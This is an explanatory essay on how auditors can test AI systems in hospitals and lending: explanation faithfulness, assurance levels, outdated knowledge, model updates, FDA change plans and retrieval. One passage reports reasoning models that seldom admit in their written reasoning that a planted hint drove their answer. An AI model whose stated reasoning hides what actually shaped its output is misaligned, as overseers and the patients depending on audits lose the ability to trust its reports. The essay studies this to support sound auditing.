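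The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone who can only query a lender's model can't see data on the lender's past applicants. O'Neil gets this data because companies provide it or regulators insist on it, and under Casper and colleagues' definitions this counts as outside-the-box access. With it she can support a claim such as "last year this lender refused one group twice as often as another with the same incomes and payment histories". An auditor doesn't need to open the model to establish that, and couldn't establish it from the weights alone.

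Her method is weaker for claims about new kinds of people or new uses. An audit of past records would have missed the danger in the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Casper and colleagues have the better case on claims that a failure is absent, that a safeguard will withstand attack, or that a model reached its outputs for acceptable reasons. To establish that a model passes tests consistently, an auditor has to test it again later.

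### Can an explanation serve as evidence?

An explanation of a model's output may not show an auditor what produced it. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) repeats the distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect what actually produced the output. A lender could give a rejected applicant a plausible explanation that has little to do with why she was rejected.

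The most common explanations are feature attributions, which rate how much each input contributed to a prediction. One method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the predictions, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small differences in how LIME makes the copies can lead to different explanations for the same patient. Another method, SHAP, divides the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline among the inputs.

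Researchers test an attribution by removing the inputs it rates highest. If the attribution is faithful, the output should change a lot. They can also keep only those inputs and see whether the output stays the same. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) covered six models that predict how goods travel. Removing the five inputs that SHAP rated highest changed the predicted probabilities by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for LIME's top five and 5.9 for five random inputs. Both methods therefore found inputs that the models used.

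How well SHAP and LIME explain a model depends on the data and the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored the faithfulness of explanations with a rank correlation, on which random explanations get about 0 and perfect ones would get 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality, partly because the wine's 11 chemical measurements are correlated with one another. Many measurements in a medical record are correlated too, so a hospital should not assume it would get the higher scores.

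The removal test can be inconclusive. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) found that SHAP's score for XGBoost, the opaque method in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, was 0.62 whether the test removed the top 3 inputs or 82. The score alone doesn't show whether the first three inputs had nearly all the influence on the model's output or the test doesn't suit that kind of model.

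An attribution can also identify the right words but omit text that lowered the model's confidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a small model that decides whether a description of a patient indicates an emergency. The model was more confident when given only the highest-rated words than when given the full description. A doctor shown only those words would not learn that the rest of the text had made the model less sure.

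Even with access to a model's internal activity, an auditor can get a wrong explanation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then altered each feature to measure its effect on the output. SHAP's ratings had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of a feature's effect, but no significant correlation with whether the feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear probe did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. If a lender correctly tells a borrower that her savings affected the decision but gets the direction wrong, she could do the opposite of what would help.

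Another kind of explanation is the reasoning a language model writes out before answering. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test of this reasoning. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing. These models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

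*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning was false. A doctor can likewise describe her reasons accurately without listing everything that influenced her. The paper also notes that a model may mention a hint that had no effect. *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys other tests, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it to see whether the answer changes. The results vary with the model and the task.

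The omission matters to an auditor even if the objection is right. Suppose a consultant's note suggests pneumonia, and the model agrees but cites only the blood results. The stated reasoning may be true, but a pharmacist would want to know whether the model had relied on the consultant's note. To find out, the auditor can delete the note and ask again. Explanations can help the auditor decide which inputs to test this way, but they can't replace the test.

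### Four levels of assurance

How confident an auditor can be in a conclusion depends partly on how much the company could be hiding. A January 2026 proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI systems defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this basis.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Usually a few weeks | Finds obvious problems; relies heavily on the company's word |
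| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Months at least | Finds carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined; may miss sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years, ongoing | Finds most concealment; assumes that the monitoring works |
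| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Designed to hold up against deliberate deception |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that the company followed its release procedure. The level describes how much confidence the audit's conclusions deserve, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

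The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all such developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible. It gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and about $1 million or more for AAL-2. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

### Auditing the developer and auditing the hospital

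These levels concern a developer's safety and security, and the proposal doesn't cover organisations that only use a developer's model. A developer could pass at AAL-4 while its model still recommended seven days of antibiotics for a pneumonia that now needs five, because the auditors wouldn't have been checking that advice.

The hospital's own audit has to cover everything between the doctor's order and the patient, because a model that is safe on its own can become unsafe as part of a larger system. The auditor would therefore draw orders from the hospital's own wards, send them through the software the hospital uses, and watch what pharmacists do with the warnings. Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen, so another hospital's results aren't enough. At a bank, the auditor would compare decisions and later repayments across groups of applicants, which the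 model's developer cannot do.

The hospital depends on the developer's audit for the weights and training data, and should at least find out which version the auditors examined, what access they had and for how long. The January proposal claims that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model itself has been audited, which is too strict for narrow claims. The pharmacists can measure how many wrong doses the checker caught on their wards in spring without knowing anything about its developer, but they need the developer's audit for claims about what the model might do in situations they haven't tested.

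### Testing whether knowledge is current

A hospital or law firm can audit the claim that a model is up to date mostly by querying it, as long as it has the right questions. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, show how to write them for German law. They looked for provisions that had changed after a model's cutoff and paired each new version with the previous one. A language model then checked whether each change was substantive, meaning that it affected things like rights, deadlines, amounts or which authority is responsible. For each substantive change, the language model wrote a case taking place after the change, and experts validated the resulting questions.

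In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to being given notice. The law required a signed document until January 2025, when email became sufficient. The old and new rules give opposite answers, so a wrong answer also shows what kind of mistake the model made. Prior and colleagues separated such questions from those about earlier events, for which the old rule is correct. The full set has 312 questions across both types.

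To test whether a model's legal knowledge is current, someone has to separate amendments that change a rule from those that change only its wording. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, had people label 759 questions whose legal provisions had been amended, and in 428 of them the rule itself had changed. When models received today's text instead of the text in force at the time of the case, their scores on these 428 questions fell by 0.45 points, on a scale where answers that agreed with the court averaged about 5. The average fall across all 759 was 0.25, so scores on the other 331 barely changed. An auditor who included every amended provision would therefore make a model's knowledge look more current than it is. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) had legally trained annotators choose the important changes in China's Civil Code for the same reason.

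The answer key should come from an official current text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work by Prior and colleagues in which language models had to update statutes by following amendment instructions. The models got the text exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

Scoring changed and unchanged rules separately can reveal errors that a good average would hide. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. They got between 80% and 100% right on two sets of ten cases about settled principles. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT got 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. With ten cases, a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the ranking of the three is unreliable. The training cutoff probably doesn't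 explain the lower scores, because the amendment was years old. The researchers suspect that older cases had too much influence, but say they can't confirm this with queries alone.

The hospital's pharmacists could start with every antibiotic guideline that has changed in the past two years. For each change, they would write orders on which the old and new rules require different warnings, and record when the new rule took effect. They would add orders of similar difficulty governed by rules that haven't changed. They would mark each answer as current, superseded or wrong in some other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker gets 285 of 300 orders right under unchanged rules and 12 of 60 under changed ones. It would score 82.5% overall but only 20% on the orders under changed rules.

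The unchanged orders also protect against overcorrection. If the hospital instructs the checker to watch for new guidance, the checker may start treating current rules as outdated. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* similarly includes false alarms on correct answers in its results for models that review other models' answers.

Sixty changed orders are a small sample, and even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. But the list of recent changes in one field is short and public, so the pharmacists can test every change instead of a sample. They still won't know exactly how doctors will phrase their orders or which other conditions patients will have, but testing several versions of each order would reduce that uncertainty.

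The pharmacists should update the test set on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, and again whenever the guideline committee publishes. As long as the snapshot and the rest of the system stay the same, each update takes little work, because they can keep the checker's earlier answers, mark them again with the new key, and run only the new questions. They should keep the questions private, because a later model might otherwise learn the answers in training. If the hospital moves to a new snapshot, they have to run the whole set again, since the old scores may not apply to it.

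The two scores, here 0.95 and 0.20, replace the invented values of *a* and *b* in the hospital's accuracy formula, and the log of orders gives *d*. With these values, the checker's accuracy would fall below 90% once changed rules governed more than about 6.7% of orders.

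## What does an update cost, and does the old audit survive it?

A checker that gets 95% of orders right under unchanged rules but only 20% under changed ones needs newer knowledge. The hospital can supply it through retrieval, or developers can put it into the weights. To do that, developers can train a new model from scratch, continue training the old one on newer text, fine-tune it on a set of new facts, or edit single facts. These four methods differ enormously in price, and each can change answers unrelated to the update.

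### Starting again or carrying on

When a developer retrains a model from scratch on old and new text together, every weight changes and the developer pays for the whole training run again. The companies behind the largest models seldom publish that price, so relative costs are easier to compare. Continued pretraining is cheaper because the developer starts from the existing weights and resumes next-word training on newer text. However, the model may forget, getting worse at older material as its weights adjust to the new.

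In *TiC-LM* (2025), a study done mostly at Apple, Li, Armandpour and colleagues compared updating a model with retraining from scratch. They divided pages from the web archive Common Crawl into 114 collections by date, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on the first collection, then updated it with each later one in turn. They also trained seven models from scratch, with cutoffs about two years apart. Those seven processed 1.16 trillion word fragments in total, 2.6 times as many as the 440 billion used for the updated model.

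Each score below is a model's log perplexity minus that of a reference model trained on text from the whole period at once. Lower is better, and a score of 0.08 means perplexity about 8% higher than the reference model's.

| Training method | Older web pages | Newest web pages | Older maths answers | Older PyTorch manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated with new text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.048 | −0.020 |
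| Updated with half new, half old text | −0.002 | 0.016 | −0.015 | 0.058 |
| Retrained about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | −0.025 | 0.035 |

The model trained only on new text fitted the newest pages best but forgot the most. Mixing old text into each update, called replay, almost removed the forgetting when the researchers also made the weight adjustments smaller over the years. The updated model then matched the retrained ones on older pages and beat them on the newest, because it did not go two years between trainings.

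Replay made the model worse at the manuals for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016 that changes quickly. Much of the old text predated PyTorch. Replay helped with mathematics, where old answers stay correct. Medicine contains both kinds of knowledge. Old text would help a model remember anatomy, but it would also retrain the model on the seven-day course of antibiotics. Li and colleagues did not test clinical guidelines, so the size of this effect in a hospital is unknown.

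They also kept pages that closely resembled pages from earlier months, because these might be corrected versions in which only a few facts had changed.

Each update can require very little training. In their smaller runs, Li and colleagues used 110 billion word fragments for the first collection and divided another 110 billion equally among the other 113. One update therefore used about a billion, less than half a percent of the 220 billion used for the last retraining. But these runs scored worse than the run that used 440 billion. No method beat retraining on every test, and on 22 general tasks the retrained model averaged 50.6 points against 49.3 for the half-and-half method. The comparison also leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which a developer might have to repeat after each update. Customers can't do any of this to a model if the company keeps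 its weights secret.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

A hospital or software company is more likely to fine-tune a finished model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A common way to do this cheaply is LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*, LoRA multiplies it by

*W* + *BA*

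where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the correction has 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Deleting the correction brings back the old model exactly. While it is in place, however, it acts on every input that passes through the layer, including orders for infections whose guidelines haven't changed.

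*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman and colleagues, made many developers wary of teaching models facts through fine-tuning. The researchers varied the share of training examples that contained facts the model didn't already know, then asked it questions without giving it any documents. The model learned these examples much more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to invent answers rose linearly as it learned them. The researchers concluded that language models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better.

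*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews possible reasons. A fine-tuned model may answer unfamiliar questions the way it learned to answer unfamiliar training examples. Newly learned names can also become more probable in contexts where they don't belong. If the antibiotic checker had this problem, training it on the five-day course for pneumonia could lead it to recommend five days for a bone infection that needs several weeks. The pharmacists would miss this error if they tested only the pneumonia orders.

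### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Methods such as MEMIT calculate a small change to the weights in the layers that most affect how the model recalls a fact, so that it gives the new answer. This takes far less computing than a training run. But when a fact changes, other answers that depend on it may need to change too. If the preferred drug for an infection changes from one that is safe for the kidneys to one that isn't, the checker should also start warning about patients with kidney failure, even though the edit changed only the preferred drug.

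RippleEdits, a collection of about 5,000 edits, tests whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change the weights got fewer than half of these related facts right, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits were harder for well-known subjects, because the model already knew so much that depended on the old fact. Common illnesses are likely to have the same problem, since a model has probably read a great deal about them.

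*SUIT* (2025) tested its own editing method and two others on 100 edits about well-known subjects. MEMIT scored 19%, AlphaEdit 21% and SUIT 26% on conclusions that follow logically from the new fact. All three scored zero on one of two tests that involve combining the new fact with another. AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% on preserving facts that should have stayed the same, while MEMIT scored 7%. Newer methods may therefore do less damage to other facts without making the edited model much better at drawing the right conclusions from the new one.

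Sometimes an edit fails to change even the fact it targets. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested the editing method MEMIT on models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Many edits failed the initial check, mainly because the names involved consisted of several word fragments, which is also true of most long drug names.

How new knowledge is presented also matters. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), models taught new information as single facts did clearly worse than models taught it through background stories, especially when they had to apply it to related questions. Replacing "seven days" with "five days" may therefore be a poor way to teach a model a revised guideline, even if the model then repeats the new number correctly.

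### Teaching a model new cancer guidelines

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning and editing on medical guidelines. They took current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, and asked Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred and the clinical difference between the two. Another language model turned this material into four kinds of exercise, all based on the same 2,530 patient cases. Clinicians repeatedly checked samples and approved 94.8% in the last round.

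Three of the formats deal with one patient at a time: short-answer questions, multiple-choice questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. The fourth, the extended matching question, describes several similar patients and gives one list of answers for all of them, so the model has to work out which treatment suits each patient. Huang and colleagues kept the training budget the same for all four formats.

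They then tested how well the models could determine a cancer's stage, meaning how far it had spread, on 1,992 real cases from an American cancer registry. They also used HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks from doctors' actual conversations with chatbots, to check whether the models had become worse at other medical work.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional score |
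|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuned, matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuned, short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuned, multiple choice | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fine-tuned, blanks | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Edited with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Matching questions worked best, and they didn't harm the model's other medical work. They worked best again when Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The results show that fine-tuning on new guidelines need not make a model worse overall, but they don't refute the 2024 warning about invented answers, which came from a different test.

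The two editing methods did much more harm. RECIPE came within a point of the best fine-tuned version on staging but cut the model's HealthBench score by 60%. The model's reasoning also got slightly worse while its answers improved. A hospital that tested only staging would have thought RECIPE nearly as good as the best method.

The gain from matching questions is modest for a hospital, since the model still got more than a third of the stages wrong. Some of the gain may come from learning oncology in general. Huang and colleagues counted every recommendation the model rejected as knowledge it lacked, whether or not the answer it chose instead came from an older guideline. The formats also differed in length and complexity, which may explain part of the difference between them. But accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.4% on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions,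 where an update matters most.

### New errors behind a higher score

When something changes, revalidation means repeating the tests that justified a use. If the hospital compares only the old and new averages, it can miss negative flips, items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the pharmacists run 100 orders through both versions of the checker. The old version gets 90 right and the new one gets 93 right, but only 86 of these are the same orders, so the new version gets 4 orders wrong that the old one got right.

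| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The net gain of 3 comes from 7 corrected errors and 4 new ones. Those 4 could do more harm than the 7 did, for example if they are all missed overdoses in patients with kidney failure. The staff may also have learned where the old version was unreliable and checked those orders by hand, but they have no such habit for the new errors.

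The averages alone leave the number of negative flips largely open. If the old version gets *R*₁ of *n* items right and the new version *R*₂, then

*R*₁ − *R*₂ ≤ negative flips ≤ *n* − *R*₂

and the number can't be below zero either. With 90 and 93 right out of 100, there could be anything from 0 to 7 negative flips. To count them, the hospital needs the result for every order, from both versions.

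Published averages can still show that some answers must have flipped. Huang and colleagues also tested their models on older questions about liver cancer, and the accuracy of the model edited with AlphaEdit fell from 63.1% to 55.7%, so at least 7.4% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. About 8% of the test's reference answers no longer match the current guideline, so the edited model could in theory have lost marks for giving up-to-date answers. That is unlikely, because all four fine-tuned versions improved on the same questions.

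The same study shows how an old answer key can make a good update look like a failure. Guidelines for the most common type of lung cancer change four to six times a year, and only 43.8% of the older lung cancer questions still had a current answer. The model trained on matching questions saw its score fall from 32.7% to 23.2% on those older questions, but rise from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer cases with current answers. The hospital has to correct the answer key before it reruns its spring tests on an updated model, or it may reject the version that learned the new guideline.

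Some flips happen by chance, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the old checker always gets 80 of the 100 orders right and gets each of the other 20 right half the time, for an average of 90. If the pharmacists run this same version twice, each of the 20 uncertain orders has a one-in-four chance of being right the first time and wrong the second. They should therefore expect 5 negative flips with no update at all, more than the 4 they found after the update. Running every order several times on both versions would show which orders really got worse.

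The gain of 3 may also be due to chance. Of the 11 orders that changed, 7 improved and 4 got worse. If improvements and new errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 55% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, the pharmacists would need about 300 orders that the old version handled correctly, with no negative flips among them, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such orders have become errors.

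Much of the old audit is still useful after an update. The hospital can reuse its test orders, its scoring rules and what it learned about how staff respond to warnings, as long as the warnings look much the same. If the developer only fine-tuned the model, findings about the original training data remain true, though they no longer describe all the data. How often the model makes a given mistake has to be measured again. Outside audits can make this expensive. An audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000, so a developer that released four versions a year and had each audited from the beginning would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year.

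### When a hosted model changes unannounced

The pharmacists can retest the checker only if they know it has changed. A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The company can change it by pointing an alias to a new snapshot, changing the filters, or running a compressed version to save computing power. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists updates by an outside model developer among the ways a medical product can change after approval.

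A hospital can check whether a cloud company has changed a model without notice by repeating the same test regularly. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the consultancy asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024 whether a nightly performance test would be enough to catch such changes. Comparing tonight's text with last month's doesn't work if the model words its answers differently each time. The hospital then has to collect a set of answers on each date and test whether the two sets differ more than two sets from the same model would.

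Suppose that on the day the pharmacists approved the checker, they sent it one borderline order 100 times and it gave a warning 30 times. Tonight the same order gets 48 warnings in 100 tries. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference. A program pools all 200 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 100 and counts the warnings in each, then repeats this thousands of times. The groups differ by 18 or more warnings in only a little over 1% of the shuffles, so the service has probably changed.

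The program can also compare full answers by scoring how similar each pair of texts is. It then calculates

*D* = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within tonight's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If the two groups come from the same model, answers from different groups should be about as similar as answers from the same group, so *D* should be close to zero. A large *D* means that answers resemble others from the same date more than those from the other date. Shuffling again shows how large *D* can get by chance.

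Borderline orders, such as one that produces a warning 30% of the time, are the most useful for this because they are more likely to show a small change to the model. An order that always produces a warning may keep doing so after the change. Even with a borderline order, the pharmacists would need nearly 1,400 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. If they run one test a night and react to any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they will get about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged service. They could reduce these by using a stricter threshold or repeating the test before calling anyone.

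An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not why or whether they are worse. To find out, the hospital would have to ask the company and rerun its medical tests. The absence of an alarm proves little about types of order that the nightly test leaves out. The reference answers must also come from the approved version. The hospital can produce more of them at any time if the model is downloadable, but if the model is secret, it has to collect enough before the model changes.

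### When the old model disappears

Keeping one snapshot protects the hospital from such surprises until the developer retires it. Suppose the hospital needs six months to validate a model. If it had started testing Claude Opus 4.5 on its release day in November 2025, it would have approved the model at the end of May 2026, when the model's knowledge was already a year old. Retirement is set for 22 January 2027, so the hospital could use the approved model for less than eight of its fourteen months of service, and would have to spend most of that time validating a replacement. If it chose Opus 5 and began on its release day, it would finish on 24 January, two days after Opus 4.5 was retired.

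A hospital that gets the model through a reseller may have even less time. T-Systems planned to withdraw Opus 5 a little over four months after its release, so a customer whose validation takes six months would lose access before finishing. The hospital would have to validate faster, find another supplier or use a model with downloadable weights. It could also keep a simpler system ready, such as software with hand-written dosing rules, so that it doesn't have to use an untested model when the current one is retired.

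While both versions are available, the hospital can send each real order to both and show staff only the warnings from the approved one. This reveals negative flips on current patients without exposing them to the new version's mistakes, and it preserves the old version's answers. Once the company retires the old model, nobody outside the company can run it. Without saved answers, the pharmacists then can't count negative flips on new test orders, and a patient who contests a decision can't find out what the model would have done with corrected information.

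### Approving changes before they happen

Makers of medical devices in the United States can get some changes approved in advance. Software with a medical purpose can count as a device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. Its recommendations aren't binding, but by law a change consistent with an approved plan doesn't need another application.

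A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results the changed device must achieve. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the protocol covers data handling, retraining, performance tests and the procedure for releasing updates. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

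For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The protocol could require the new version to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases in a specified test, with at least 30% of its warnings correct. If the new version catches 83% of cases and 32% of its warnings are correct, the maker can release it without another review but has to document the change and the analysis. If it catches 78%, the plan doesn't cover its release. The maker can't then lower the threshold on its own, because changes to the plan generally need the FDA's approval too.

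An update could meet these two thresholds and still introduce negative flips. A retrained alert could catch more cases overall while missing cancer patients whom the old one would have caught. The maker could add a limit on newly missed cases to the protocol, or separate thresholds for different patient groups, and the FDA could look for such limits when it reviews the plan.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version, explains what falls outside a plan. A maker has to reassess any change the plan doesn't list, and any listed change that used methods other than the plan's or missed the required results. It will usually need a new application for these changes. If it makes a significant change outside the plan, it also has to get the plan approved again for the changed device. Major changes to the device's intended use also need a new notification to the FDA, so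 the maker of an alert for adults couldn't extend it to newborns by passing the yearly test.

The FDA also keeps updates made under an approved change plan, which it doesn't review individually, from becoming the standard for the next product. Many makers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they have to compare theirs with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

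These plans are voluntary. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found most makers of AI devices had no plan and called this a "missed opportunity".

The FDA has authorised a change plan for at least one product that uses a language model. FDA records show that on 23 December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication, along with that plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, which mentions events from March 2026, says that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative device. This may be because the company did not announce the clearance until June 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that UpDoc carries out a treatment plan specified by a healthcare provider, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface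 built around fixed rules. The case is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would approve changes in advance for a language model that chooses treatments itself.

A device built on another company's language model also fits these plans badly, because the device maker has to describe each change beforehand, but the model's developer decides what changes and when. In August 2026, the FDA asked how to deal with this in a discussion paper on generative devices. The paper does not change any rules, but it raises the possibility of retesting a changed device on the same abilities that were tested before its approval. A change plan would be one way to arrange this. The tests would cover the finished device, including its instructions and filters, not just the language model.

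The paper also suggests a confidential file in which a model developer could describe its model and promise to notify device makers of updates. This would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose such information. Even with notice, a device maker could test a new snapshot before switching to it only if the old one stayed available long enough.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards is closer. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before approval covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a good argument for monitoring, but Innolitics sells its services to device makers, who would save money on early studies. Monitoring also detects a dangerous error only after the device has made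 it, when a patient may already have taken the wrong dose.

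## Does retrieving current documents solve the problem?

Retrieval could prevent many errors caused by outdated knowledge without changing the model's weights. When the guideline committee shortens a course of treatment, a librarian replaces one document in the collection that the hospital's antibiotic checker searches.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much a model can gain from having the right text. Epstein, a general practitioner at Monash University, wrote 142 questions about Australian rules, such as those on subsidised medicines, billing and vaccination. Twenty-eight models answered each question twice, once without the clause that contains the rule and once with it. Without the clause, the models got between 51.5% and 92.7% of the questions right. In 791 cases a model got at least one of the two versions wrong, and in 684 of these (86%) it was wrong without the clause and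 right with it. One question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong without the clause, 25 of them by giving the previous rule, and all 28 got it right with the clause.

Some clauses contain a number or term from the answer word for word, but the share was still 81% on questions where the clause did not. The bigger limitation is that Epstein supplied the exact clause he had used to write each question. A hospital's system has to find that clause among thousands of others, and it may find an old one instead.

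### From the library to the citation

Someone first has to decide which documents the system may search. The hospital might load its own antibiotic policy and the national guidelines, or let the system search the web. Loaded documents can be out of date if a ward uploads its 2019 protocol, or if nobody removes the seven-day pneumonia guideline when the five-day one replaces it. The open web has no list of documents to audit, but if the hospital loads its own, an auditor can compare them with the guideline committee's list of current ones and ask who is responsible for withdrawing outdated ones.

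Software then builds an index by cutting each document into passages and, usually, storing an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cutting can separate a recommendation from the date on the document's title page, or from a notice that the committee has withdrawn it. The index is also a copy, so a guideline that the librarian has replaced may remain searchable until the software rebuilds the index. An auditor can test for this by searching for a sentence that occurs only in a withdrawn text.

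When an order comes in, the system turns it into a query and fetches the passages with the most similar embeddings. A passage can be similar to the query even if it is no longer valid. The seven-day and five-day guidelines may differ by only a few words, so both match a pneumonia order about equally well. An auditor can rerun past queries and count how often the results include the current passage.

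Many systems then reorder the results, for example by date or publisher. Sorting by date helps only if the dates are right, and the date stored with a file may be the day somebody last saved it. The auditor can read the ranking rule and compare the stored dates with the documents.

The system next combines the best few passages with the order and its instructions into a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt may include an outdated passage beside a current one, or a recommendation without the exception printed two pages later. Finding the right update isn't always enough. In one experiment in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), the search always ranked the correct update first. On questions that required linking two facts, the system still scored at least 64 points lower than when the model had the full text, although the paper notes that the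 model's reasoning ability may have contributed. An auditor needs the exact prompt for each order, so the hospital has to save it.

The model bases its answer on both the prompt and what it learned in training, and it can misinterpret even the right passage. One of Epstein's clauses allowed an exception in "exceptional circumstances". When given the clause, only 15 of the 28 models answered correctly, and the other 13 replied that no exception applied.

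Finally, the system attaches a citation. In some designs the model writes it, and in others the software lists whatever it retrieved. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for comparing whole AI systems instead of single models, values retrieval because people can inspect the evidence and track its versions. It also warns that a citation can make an answer based on an old or badly matched document look more trustworthy.

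Retrieval is still a large improvement for auditors over relying on knowledge stored in a model's weights. Nobody can inspect the weights to look up which edition of a guideline the model learned. With retrieval, if the hospital saves the query, the retrieved passages, the prompt and the answer, an auditor can establish a year later which edition the model received for a particular patient.

### When the document is out of date

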